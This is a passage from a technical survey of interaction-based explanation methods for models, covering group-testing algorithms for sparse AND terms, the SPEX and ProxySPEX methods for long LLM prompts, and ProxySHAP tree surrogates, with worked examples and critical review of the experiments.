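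For AND terms, a test is a group of features that we remove together. This switches off every term that contains at least one of them, so the output is the total weight of the remaining terms. The drop from the full input's output is the total weight of the terms switched off.

Take six features and the function

$$f = 2x_1x_2 + 3x_3x_6 + 5x_4x_5x_6,$$

which we pretend not to know. Let the two test groups be G = {1, 2, 3} and H = {1, 4, 5}. Four queries are enough to sort the terms by which groups they hit:

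| Removed | Features kept | Output | Terms counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and H | 6 | 0 | those that avoid both groups |
| G | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | those that avoid G |
| H | 2, 3, 6 | 3 | those that avoid H |
| nothing | all | 10 | all |

The terms that contain no members of either group sum to 0. Those with members of H but not G sum to 5 − 0 = 5, those with members of G but not H sum to 3 − 0 = 3, and those with members of both sum to 10 − 5 − 3 + 0 = 2. Erginbas and colleagues call these four classes bins. The algorithms discard, or prune, any bin whose sum is zero and keep splitting the others.

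Suppose we have already identified the terms with coefficients 3 and 5 and want to know whether the remaining bin contains feature 2. Removing only feature 2 gives an output of 8, which equals the sum of the two known terms, so every term in the bin contains feature 2. Splitting stops when only one set of at most d features fits all the test results, and the bin's sum is then the coefficient of that set. The attributions are then computed from the coefficients as usual. For example, feature 6 has Shapley value 3/2 + 5/3, or about 3.17.

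### Two algorithms and their cost

The fully adaptive algorithm chooses each group based on earlier answers, using a procedure that Frank Hwang published in 1972. The procedure divides the features into d groups and tests each one. When a group contains a member of the hidden set, the procedure halves it repeatedly until a single feature is left, sets that feature aside and tests the rest of the group again. This finds a set of up to d features in on the order of $d\log(n/d)$ tests. The algorithm finishes one bin before starting the next so it can subtract the terms it has already found, and each split takes one query. With s terms, there are never more than s non-empty bins at the same depth, so the algorithm needs on the order of $sd\log(n/d)$ queries in total.

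The disadvantage is that the queries must run one after another. The partially adaptive algorithm instead applies a fixed list of about $d^2\log n$ groups to every bin. For any d features and any other feature, some group contains the other feature and none of the d. The hidden set therefore consists of exactly those features that appear in no group disjoint from it. The algorithm can query all bins at the same depth in one round and find their sums by solving a system of equations like the one in the example.

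*Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier algorithm that adds the features one at a time and needs about sn queries, whatever the degree. The table compares the formulas for the largest circuit in the experiments below (n = 3,719, s = 3,611, d = 16). It omits constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Algorithm | Queries | For this circuit | Successive rounds |
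|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues | $sn$ | 13.4 million | 3,719 |
| Partially adaptive | $sd^2\log n$ | 11 million | 3,000 |
| Hybrid of the two new algorithms | $sd\log n$ | 685,000 | 58,000 |
| Fully adaptive | $sd\log(n/d)$ | 454,000 | 454,000 |

The fully adaptive algorithm clearly saves queries. The partially adaptive one barely improves on the older method here, and it does worse with larger edges, because $d^2\log n$ soon exceeds $n$ and testing features individually then takes fewer queries.

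A counting argument shows that no algorithm can do much better than the fully adaptive one. If the weights are whole numbers from 1 to s, describing a hypergraph takes at least $sd\log_2(n/d)$ bits in the worst case. Each query returns a whole number between 0 and s², which gives at most $\log_2(s^2+1)$ bits. Dividing the first quantity by the second shows that a hypergraph as large as this circuit needs at least 19,000 queries in the worst case. In general, the lower bound is of order $sd\log(n/d)/\log s$, so the fully adaptive algorithm is within a factor of order log s of the best possible.

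These bounds assume that each query returns the total weight of the edges in the chosen set. If a query revealed only whether the set contains an edge, learning a general hypergraph would take at least order $(2s/d)^{d/2}$ queries, a lower bound that *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) attributes to Angluin and Chen. For the circuit's dimensions, this is about $10^{21}$ queries. The 2026 paper and *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (2025) avoid this bound by assuming that the edges are placed at random.

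### Circuits and metabolic networks

Erginbas and colleagues tested the fully adaptive algorithm on simulated queries to nine standard circuits and nine metabolic networks. The circuits have 243 to 3,719 vertices and about as many edges, each joining at most 17 vertices. The metabolic networks have 485 to 1,877 chemical compounds as vertices but only 29 to 73 edges, with up to 331 compounds in an edge.

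The paper describes each of these edges as a single chemical reaction, but the edges are probably whole pathways, since no ordinary reaction involves 331 compounds and a bacterium has far more than 73 reactions. This doesn't affect the test of the algorithm, because large edges are the harder case. For the network with the 331-compound edge, the formulas give 31,000 queries for the fully adaptive algorithm and 71,000 for the method of Wendler and colleagues. The advantage is smaller than for the circuit because the largest edge contains a sixth of all the vertices.

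These hypergraphs are a useful test because their edges overlap in ways that random ones do not. The test is otherwise easy because every edge has weight 1 and every answer is exact. The theorem therefore already guarantees perfect recovery, which leaves only the number of queries to measure.

### What the fixed-query method assumed

Two years earlier, Kang and several of the same co-authors had published *Learning to Understand*, which gives a non-adaptive method: it fixes all its queries in advance, so they can run at the same time. The queries scatter the terms into bins, and some bins receive only one term. The method identifies that term and subtracts it from the other bins that contain it, which often leaves another term alone in its bin. In a simulation with 100 terms and 1,000 features, the method recovered the function perfectly from about 100,000 queries.

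For terms of up to d features, it needs order $sd\log n$ queries, nearly the same number as the fully adaptive algorithm. The guarantee holds only as n grows, with d growing no faster than about $n^{0.409}$, and it assumes that the sets with non-zero coefficients are drawn uniformly at random. Such functions are rather strange, because they would contain almost no single features or pairs. Of all the sets of at most five features out of 1,000, 99.5% have exactly five. A version without a degree limit draws from all subsets, so a typical term would have about 500 of the 1,000 features.

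The paper acknowledges that real terms are correlated, since words that interact strongly in pairs tend to reappear together in larger terms. It argues that an algorithm could exploit these correlations, which may be true, but the proof for this method assumes there are none, because terms that share many features tend to land in the same bins. The 2026 algorithms need no assumption about where the terms are.

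### Long terms and random masks

A uniformly random mask includes all 20 features of a 20-feature AND with probability 1 in 1,048,576. A log of a million random masks has a 39% chance of containing no such mask, in which case the data contain no evidence of the term. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) justifies dropping long terms because they are so rarely active, and ignoring a 20-feature AND of weight 1 adds only a millionth to the mean squared error. But the term equals 1 at the original input, which is the one we want to explain, and its 20 features share a Shapley credit of 1.

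Chosen queries remove this problem. The adaptive algorithms start from the full input, where every term is on, and a long term stays on until a test group contains one of its variables.

Keeping each feature with probability above 1/2 also helps, but Erginbas and colleagues argue that random masks face an unavoidable trade-off. To distinguish an AND of 19 features from the AND of those 19 and one more, a mask must keep the 19 and remove the extra one. The standard guarantees for sparse recovery require the terms to be nearly uncorrelated over the masks, which forces the probability of keeping a feature below about 0.17. At that probability, only about one mask in 400 trillion distinguishes the two terms.

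This shows that the standard proof fails for AND terms, but random masks may still recover them, because the guarantees give conditions that are sufficient for recovery but not necessary. If each mask keeps each feature with probability 0.95, one mask in 53 distinguishes the two terms, and both are on in more than a third of all masks. Finding the right sets among so many candidates is harder, and the adaptive search does this efficiently.

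### Terms that cancel

Pruning is safe only if every bin that sums to zero is empty. Erginbas and colleagues therefore assume that no non-empty subset of the non-zero coefficients sums to zero. Edge counts always satisfy this because they are positive, but models often have terms of both signs, which can cancel.

Consider the OR of two features, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. The output is 1 for the full input and still 1 after we remove feature 1. The algorithm therefore rules out all terms containing feature 1, although there are two, with coefficients 1 and −1. It then returns $x_2$, which is wrong when feature 1 is the only one present. An OR describes redundancy, such as two sentences in a document stating the same fact, so this failure could easily occur in practice. For XOR, $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, the output for the full input is 0, so the algorithm stops after one query.

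Wendler and colleagues run into the same problem with a customer who values sets of products. A tablet is worth 2, a laptop 2 and a pen 1. The laptop adds nothing for someone who has the tablet, and the tablet and pen together are worth 4. They use AND terms for missing products, with coefficients 4, −1, −2, −2 and 1. These sum to zero because owning no products is worth 0. A search that began with this sum would end immediately, so they start it one step later.

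They also prove that cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are independent draws from continuous distributions. This result doesn't apply to an OR of weight w, because its coefficients are w, w and −w, which are not independent.

The algorithms need only the bins that tests can create to have non-zero sums, which is a weaker condition. The three-word function from earlier, $-3x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 + 8x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$, shows the difference. Its coefficients −3 and 3 sum to zero, but any bin that contains both $x_1$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ also contains $x_1x_2$, which has coefficient 8. Every non-empty bin has a non-zero sum, so the search succeeds.

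Choosing the queries does not prevent cancellation if the search prunes on plain sums. The Kushilevitz–Mansour search for parity terms avoids it by estimating sums of squares, which cannot cancel. For AND terms of bounded size, Bshouty and Mazzawi prove that order $s\log n/\log s$ fixed queries determine any hypergraph with s edges, whatever the signs of the weights. Their proof shows that such queries exist but gives no practical way to find them or decode the answers. Whether an efficient algorithm can do without the assumption is an open question. One can still check the recovered function by comparing it with the model on fresh masks. For the OR above, a quarter of random masks would reveal the error.

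### Noise

The error variance of an AND coefficient doubles with each additional feature, as explained in the first section. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also prove this in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*. With ten features, if the 1,024 outputs have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the coefficient's error has standard deviation 32σ, so 0.01 in the outputs becomes 0.32. Reducing it to 0.01 would require averaging 1,024 runs of each of the 1,024 masks, or about a million runs in total.

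The factor of 32 applies when any subset of the ten features may have its own term. If we know that the ten-feature AND is the only term, we can subtract the output for the empty input from the output for the full input to get its coefficient with an error of 1.4σ. If there are several known terms, we can fit their coefficients to as many outputs as we like. Sparsity therefore removes much of the amplification once we know which terms are present.

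Noisy outputs make the terms hard to find because the sum of an empty bin is almost never exactly zero. An algorithm that prunes only exact zeros therefore keeps nearly every bin, and the number of bins can double with each test. A threshold would limit this but might discard small terms. Errors in the coefficients found early also enter every later subtraction. Many small but real terms would have much the same effect as noise. Erginbas and colleagues leave noisy outputs as an open problem and suggest noise-tolerant group tests, particularly for the partially adaptive algorithm.

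*Learning to Understand* has a theorem for noise, but it adds the noise to the bin sums instead of the model's outputs. Each bin sum is a signed sum of many outputs, so noise in the outputs could add up to much larger noise in the bin sums. The theorem also assumes that all the non-zero coefficients have the same size, though according to the paper, a minimum size should be enough in practice.

One could instead recover parity terms, which are less sensitive to noise, and convert them to AND terms, as Kang and colleagues do in SPEX, their method for long prompts. The conversion is exact for the surrogate, but it also amplifies errors. It multiplies the parity coefficient of a ten-feature set by $(-2)^{10}$, so an error of 0.001 in that coefficient changes the set's AND coefficient by about 1.

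## Long prompts: finding interactions among hundreds of words

A film review of 1,000 words has about 8 trillion sets of five words. Methods that fit a coefficient for every set up to a given order, such as the usual estimators for Faith-Shap, become infeasible at a few dozen words. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) uses masks fixed in advance to recover the few hundred largest parity terms without listing the sets. Kang and colleagues tested it on inputs of up to 2,047 words.

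### Turning an answer into a number

For a sentiment classifier, f is the logit of the positive class, the raw score before its conversion to a probability. For a model that writes text, Kang and colleagues first run the full prompt and store the answer, a string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$. Then they mask the prompt and compute how likely the model is to write the same answer:

$$f(x) = \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^m \ln P(y_j \mid \text{masked prompt},\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

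This is the average log-probability per token, or the negative logarithm of the perplexity. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the score is −1.15. The model doesn't write a new answer for each mask, so a lower score can mean that it would now give a different answer or phrase the same answer differently. For a true-or-false question, f is the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", which avoids this ambiguity.

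To remove a word, these methods replace it with a marker that stands for an unknown word. In images, they blur the removed patches. Models rarely see such inputs otherwise, so their outputs on them may not be meaningful. Decker, Tresp and Buettner show in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on inputs altered to produce an explanation. The choice of replacement also affects comparisons between attribution methods. For image models, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that replacing pixels with zeros favours different methods than replacing them with random noise, even when the model is linear.

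### Sums and signs

The basic idea of the search comes from *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013). Suppose a model with four features computes $f = 3\chi_{12} - 2\chi_3$, which we pretend not to know. We pick a random set of features, say R = {1, 4}, and run the model on the empty mask and on the mask that keeps only the features in R. The outputs are 1 and −5.

The parity of a set S has the same value at both masks if S shares an even number of features with R, and opposite values if it shares an odd number. The two runs therefore sort the 16 coefficients into an even bin and an odd bin. Half the sum of the outputs, −2, is the total of the coefficients in the even bin, and half the difference, 3, is the total in the odd bin. Engineers call this summing of coefficients aliasing. With b random sets instead of one, the $2^b$ masks made by combining them sort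 the coefficients into $2^b$ bins.

To find out which sets the totals belong to, we flip feature 1 in both masks, which gives {1} and {4}, and compute the totals again. Every coefficient whose set contains feature 1 changes sign, and the others stay the same. The table shows the results for each feature, with R = {1, 4} and with a different random set, R = {1, 3}.

| Feature flipped | {1, 4}, even | {1, 4}, odd | {1, 3}, even | {1, 3}, odd | {1, 3}, odd, minus $3\chi_{12}$ |
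|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

With R = {1, 4}, the odd total always has size 3 and changes sign when we flip either feature 1 or feature 2, so the term is $3\chi_{12}$. The even total changes sign only when we flip feature 3, which gives $-2\chi_3$. With R = {1, 3}, both terms land in the odd bin. Its total has size 1 in some rows and 5 in others, which can't happen with a single term. Once we know $3\chi_{12}$, we can subtract it with the right sign in each row, leaving $-2\chi_3$.

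Here the subtraction only confirms a term we already had. In a larger problem, it isolates terms that share a bin in every grouping, as in the fixed-query method for AND terms. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) extends the method to noisy outputs and proves that three groupings are enough if the terms are few and randomly placed, each grouping has at least 0.41 times as many bins as terms, and the algorithm can always recognize a term alone in its bin. With 256 bins per grouping, that allows about 630 terms.

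### Using an error-correcting code

With 1,000 features and three groupings of 256 bins, flipping the features one at a time would take 1,001 × 768 = 768,768 runs.

SPEX flips whole sets of features instead. If a bin contains only one term S, its total changes sign when the flipped set contains an odd number of the members of S. Each flipped set, or shift, therefore gives one parity bit about S, and the shifts must be chosen so that a few bits identify S.

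Kang and colleagues take the shifts from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code. Such a code appends check bits to a message, each the parity of a fixed subset of the message's bits. A receiver can then correct up to t wrong bits anywhere in the combined string. Here the message is a string of n bits that marks which features belong to S. The signs reveal the check bits but not the message.

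The trick is to write down a message of all zeros, followed by the observed check bits, and to treat the result as a damaged transmission. Since S is small, a message of zeros is nearly right. It is wrong in exactly |S| places, so the decoder recovers S whenever

$$|S| + \text{number of wrong signs} \le t .$$

Kang and colleagues set t = 5. A pair can therefore be found despite three wrong signs, while a five-word term needs every sign to be right. (A second decoder uses the sizes of the totals as well. It tries again with the least certain signs reversed, so it can sometimes correct more errors than this.)

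The number of shifts is about $t \log_2 n$, which gives a budget of

$$3 \cdot 2^8 \cdot 5 \cdot \log_2 1000 \approx 38{,}000$$

model runs for 1,000 features. The actual number is 43,008, because the available code lengths force the count up to 55 shifts, plus the unshifted masks: 3 × 256 × 56.

The rest is message passing between bins and terms:

1. Decode every bin. Accept a set only if it belongs in that bin and its predicted signs match the observed totals closely.
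2. Estimate its coefficient by correcting the signs of the totals and averaging them over the shifts. If several groupings find the same set, average their estimates.
3. Subtract the term from its bin in each of the three groupings, and decode the changed bins again.
4. Stop when no bin yields a new term.

Kang and colleagues report that the original form of the 2015 algorithm failed on every problem in their paper. SPEX has no accuracy theorem of its own.

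### When the search works

The large terms must not collide too often. If there are 100 of them, a given term has about a 68% chance of being alone in its bin in each grouping, and it shares a bin in all three groupings only about 3% of the time. Subtraction usually resolves those cases.

Small terms are harder to handle because every bin also contains a vast number of them. Suppose the terms too small to find hold 30% of the variance of f. The random grouping spreads this variance evenly over 256 bins, so each bin's total has an error of about $\sqrt{0.3/256}$, or 3.4% of the standard deviation of f. This error acts as noise for SPEX, even if the model always gives the same output for the same mask. A coefficient of that size accounts for only 0.12% of the variance, so such terms matter only in large numbers.

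Long texts can have that many. If 1,000 words each have a separate effect of equal size, each coefficient accounts for 0.1% of the variance and about four of them fall in each bin. SPEX needs sparsity, so it finds almost nothing in this case, even though the function has degree 1 and ordinary linear regression on the same masks would recover it.

The sparsity also has to be in the parity basis. A ten-word AND, for example, has 1,024 equal parity terms, which would put at least four terms in every non-empty bin. Of these terms, 386 involve more than five words, and the decoder usually couldn't recover them even if each were alone in its bin. The group tests of the previous section would find this AND easily if the outputs were exact.

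### Faithfulness on three tasks

Kang and colleagues used 160 movie reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. They also took 100 questions each from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered both sets. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two. The table gives the average $R^2$ on 10,000 fresh random masks per input:

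| Input | SPEX | Best linear fit | Best Faith-Banzhaf fit | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | – | −6.77 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – | −5.29 |
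| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | −0.31 |

A dash means no interaction method was feasible at that length. SPEX beats the linear fits in every row, so interactions matter for how these models respond to random masks. The comparison with SHAP is unfair because Shapley values are meant to add up to the change in output, not to predict the output at random masks.

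The scores for the shortest inputs mean little because the budget is 16,128 or 21,504 runs, and an input with 14 features has only 16,384 masks. For HotpotQA questions with up to 14 sentences, the same budget would cover every mask and give an $R^2$ of 1 instead of 0.87. At moderate lengths, Faith-Banzhaf is sometimes slightly better. Kang and colleagues add that a penalized regression on all low-degree parity terms, when feasible, usually beats the Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap fits, and that a refined SPEX would choose between such a regression and the full search.

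SPEX is the only interaction method left for the longest inputs. Its advantage over a linear fit ranges from 0.04 to 0.14 in the rows for inputs of more than 200 words. On reviews of more than 1,024 words, it keeps an average of 82 terms, fewer than one per ten words, and leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.

That advantage depends on the budget. The ProxySPEX experiments of Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ masks, which is about 9,000 to 36,000 for 500 words. SPEX was competitive with a sparse linear fit only at the largest budgets. Surrogate trees reach the same accuracy with about a tenth of the runs, as the next section explains. Kang and colleagues had earlier found that SPEX often beat linear models at small budgets. The later comparison used other models and partly different data, so both results can be right, but someone limited to a few thousand runs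 has little reason to choose SPEX.

### Removing words and matching human labels

The removal test uses the surrogate to pick the r features whose removal should change the output most, removes them from the real prompt, and divides the change in the output by the output's original size. On inputs with 32 to 63 features, SPEX was about as good as second-order methods on reviews and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, it beat the linear methods.

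These effects vary widely in size. According to the charts on a poster by Kang and colleagues, removing three to seven words from a review changed its score by roughly 80% to 220%, enough in many cases to reverse the classification. On the question-answering datasets DROP and HotpotQA, the changes were around 1% or less. The measure itself may explain part of this difference, since adding a constant to f changes the ratio without changing anything about the model. Still, a method can win this comparison on question answering without finding anything that noticeably affects the answer.

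HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues computed the average share of human-labelled sentences in each method's ten strongest interactions. SPEX led third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf by 8.8, 9.2 and 6.2 percentage points at 1,344, 5,376 and 21,504 runs, though no method scored much above 30%.

A perfect score is impossible here. Two labelled sentences form only three non-empty sets, so the other seven interactions must each include an unlabelled sentence. The highest possible score is about 77% with two labelled sentences and about 92% with three. Even so, a score of 30% means that people considered most of the sentences in the top interactions unnecessary. The measure also gives a single labelled sentence as much credit as a pair of labelled sentences, so a high score would not prove that the model had combined them.

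In a more convincing example, the question is on which weekday a certain magazine comes out, and the magazine is identified only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. Answering it takes one sentence about the actor and two about the magazine. The strongest three-way interaction SPEX found among 128 sentences consisted of exactly these three.

### A trolley and a basketball

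Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever".

SHAP attributed the model's failure to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was reacting to the familiar puzzle as a whole. A follow-up paper, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tested this by rewriting the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

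This is stronger evidence than any $R^2$ because it uses complete, readable prompts and measures the model's actual answers. It shows that SPEX found the right words, but it doesn't quite establish a four-way interaction. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" might have worked equally well, and that control is missing.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got the same puzzle right only 11.8% of the time, apparently for different reasons. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the last sentence, about the muscle strain. That sentence should make the right answer easier, yet deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8%.

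In an image experiment, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B described a picture of a dog with a basketball as "A dog playing with a basketball." The picture was divided into 48 patches, and the value function was the log-probability of that original answer. Patches of the dog and the ball had positive interactions, as one would expect if the answer needs both. Patches showing different parts of the dog had negative interactions, which indicates redundancy, since showing more of the dog adds less once some of it is visible.

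### From random masks to the full prompt

A high $R^2$ on random masks means that the surrogate fits well when about half the prompt's words are missing. For a text of 1,000 words, only about one random mask in seven billion keeps 600 or more. So the surrogate can still be badly wrong on the full prompt, as with the majority function earlier.

The surrogate does make predictions near the full prompt. If we remove only word i, it predicts that the output falls by

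$$2\sum_{S \ni i} (-1)^{|S|}F(S).$$

Many small coefficients that SPEX has missed can add up in this sum. Checking the prediction requires running the full prompt and each of the 1,000 prompts with one word missing. This takes 1,001 runs, only 2.3% of the number SPEX has already used.

Some methods estimate these one-word effects directly. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all of them to within a given error, using a number of model evaluations that doesn't grow with prompt length. Their guarantee requires the model's higher-order responses around the full prompt to shrink fast enough. Their method also needs gradients, so it doesn't work on models like GPT-4o mini that can only be queried. They point out that surrogates fitted to masked prompts have no formal accuracy guarantee for modern models. But one-word effects miss redundancy,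 such as the OR of two sentences in the previous section, which is one reason to compute interactions.

### What an interaction means to a reader

Even a correct interaction may not tell a reader much. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades explanation methods on five levels of evidence. (Yu also co-wrote SPEX.) For HotpotQA, Sanchez and Yu find a "persistent semantic gap" between the interactions and the human annotations. They rate SPEX as partly meeting the standards for basic accuracy and relevance, for grounding in expert knowledge, and for use in new settings. They consider two others unaddressed: whether different people would understand its output in the same way, and whether anyone has confirmed its findings with new experiments.

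Their main objection is that the annotations are a flat list, while SPEX returns combinations. (They call it a list of words, but Kang and colleagues used sentence labels.) The list doesn't show whether the model needs two sentences together or can use either one, although the interaction has opposite signs in these two cases. Comparing the top interactions with the list therefore can't confirm how the sentences interact, which is what SPEX adds to a ranking of single sentences.

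Better labels would help, such as annotations of which sentences depend on each other and which are interchangeable. Researchers could also test interactions by editing prompts, as in the trolley experiment. The assessment covers only HotpotQA, so its verdict on new experiments doesn't account for the trolley result. But that result comes from one rewritten puzzle, which is little evidence for a method meant to explain long prompts in general.

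## Tree surrogates, attention heads and training examples: using hierarchy

SPEX makes no assumption about which sets of words have large parity terms, so it needs tens of thousands of model runs on a long prompt. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many because it uses what Butler and colleagues call hierarchy, a pattern they observed in the terms SPEX finds. When a set of words has a large coefficient, the smaller sets formed by dropping one word usually have large coefficients too.

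### Boosted trees as the surrogate

ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Run the model on masks drawn uniformly at random.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Boosting adds decision trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees with the recursion described earlier, and keep the largest.
4. Refit the kept coefficients to the model's outputs by regression, if cross-validation favours it.

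On reviews of 256 to 512 words and on captioned images, a surrogate with about 200 coefficients had about the same $R^2$ as the full set of trees. By comparison, even the smallest setting in the search, 500 trees of depth 3, can have 11,000 parity terms.

Greedy trees suit hierarchical functions because each split can build on earlier ones. If the function is a single parity of several features, no first split reduces the error. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves bounds for a single tree when $s$ of $n$ features affect the output. If the leap complexity defined earlier is 1, a greedy tree needs on the order of $2^s \log n$ masks, unless the coefficients happen to cancel. If the leap complexity is larger, a greedy tree needs exponentially many masks in $n$, although an exhaustive search for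 the best tree would still need only about $2^s \log n$.

This explains why hierarchy helps, but it guarantees nothing for long prompts, since $2^s$ is enormous if 100 words matter. A single tree needs a separate leaf for every combination of those words, while boosting can fit different groups of words with different trees. Butler and colleagues simulated a function with ten random five-feature terms plus terms for all their subsets, about 300 in total. Boosted trees fitted it far better than random forests, neural networks or linear regression. Boosted trees did poorly when the function had only the ten five-feature terms, although it was then thirty times sparser.

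### How hierarchical the terms are

Let $\mathcal{F}_k$ be the k sets with the largest coefficients. The direct subset rate asks, for each of these sets, what share of the sets with one feature fewer also belong to $\mathcal{F}_k$:

$$\mathrm{DSR} = \frac1k \sum_{S \in \mathcal{F}_k} \frac{\#\{i \in S : S \setminus \{i\} \in \mathcal{F}_k\}}{|S|} .$$

The empty set counts as 1. Butler and colleagues give an example with four terms:

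| Set | Sets with one feature fewer | Share in $\mathcal{F}_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 |
| {1} | none | 1 |
| {2} | none | 1 |
| {1, 3} | {1}, {3} | 1/2 |

The average is 7/8. The paper's appendix adds two measures. The looser one, the staircase rate, is the share of sets that one can build up one feature at a time without leaving $\mathcal{F}_k$, which is 1 here. The stricter one, the strong hierarchy rate, is the share of sets whose subsets are all in $\mathcal{F}_k$, which is 3/4.

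They measured these rates on 20 film reviews classified by DistilBERT and 20 captioned images scored by CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches a picture. The direct subset rate was above 80% at every k they tried. The staircase rate was close to 100%, and the strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as k grew.

A high direct subset rate is fairly easy to get. Single features score 1 whenever the constant term is large, so a purely additive function has a perfect rate. Pairs also score well if most features have large single terms. With 90 such features out of 100, adding 109 random pairs gives a rate of about 95%. Hierarchy also depends on the basis. The AND of three words has eight parity terms of equal size and a perfect rate, but in the AND basis it is one isolated term.

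The way Butler and colleagues obtained the coefficients may also bias the results towards hierarchy. They ran SPEX on each input until its $R^2$ exceeded 0.9, whereas SPEX had averaged 0.76 on reviews of this length in earlier experiments. The inputs were therefore either unusually easy or unusually well sampled. SPEX also tolerates fewer wrong signs for larger sets, so it is most likely to miss a large set whose subsets all have small coefficients. The missing terms hold less than 10% of the variance, which limits this bias. But both models are small encoders, and nobody measured the rate for the Llama models that answered questions in the same paper. Boosted trees predicted the Llama models' outputs well, but this is only indirect evidence of hierarchy.

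### Accuracy for a given number of runs

Butler and colleagues compared the methods on reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images, at the budgets given in the previous section. The $R^2$ of ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to zero. The gap widened with more masks, because LASSO soon stopped improving.

SPEX needed 8.6 to 12.8 times as many model runs as ProxySPEX to reach the same $R^2$ on reviews, and 6.7 to 9.0 times as many on captions, according to a poster by Butler and colleagues. ProxySPEX was only about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, because it has to fit thousands of trees. ProxySPEX is most useful for models that are slow or expensive to run.

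LASSO is a weak baseline for the captioned images. They have 60 to 85 features, and so at most 3,570 pairs, which is few enough to include every pair in a regression. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tried such regressions on other problems in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* and found them competitive with trees, and sometimes better, until the number of terms became too large.

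Thies and colleagues also object that deep trees have so many Fourier coefficients that ProxySPEX users must discard most of them, and that the final scores describe the trees instead of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes scores directly from the leaves, without using the coefficients.

To see how this works for Shapley values, take a leaf with value c that a mask reaches if it keeps the r features in R and removes the l features in L. If we restore the features in random order, a feature in R switches the leaf on only if it comes after the rest of R and before all of L. A feature in L switches it off only if it comes after all of R and before the rest of L. Their shares are therefore

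$$\frac{c\,(r-1)!\,l!}{(r+l)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{c\,r!\,(l-1)!}{(r+l)!} .$$

The tree used earlier returns 5 or 1 according to $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$, and 2 or 0 according to $x_3$ otherwise:

| Leaf | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (keeps 1 and 2) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 (keeps 1, removes 2) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 (keeps 3, removes 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 1 |

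These are the values the expansion gave. Thies and colleagues derive the corresponding weights for interactions, so the computation needed for each score grows only with the number of nodes.

They then use the same model runs to estimate the interactions in the remaining error, f minus the trees, and add them to the result. This correction removes bias but adds noise, and for interactions of up to k of the n features, the noise variance can grow like $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs. They recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the runs far outnumber $n^{k-1}$, which is 10,000 for triples among 100 features.

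ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. It also draws masks evenly over all sizes, which addresses the earlier objection to computing Shapley values from uniformly random masks. In many of the tabular tests the explained model was a set of boosted trees, which favours a tree surrogate, but ProxySHAP also did better on transformers and other non-tree models.

### Attention heads as features

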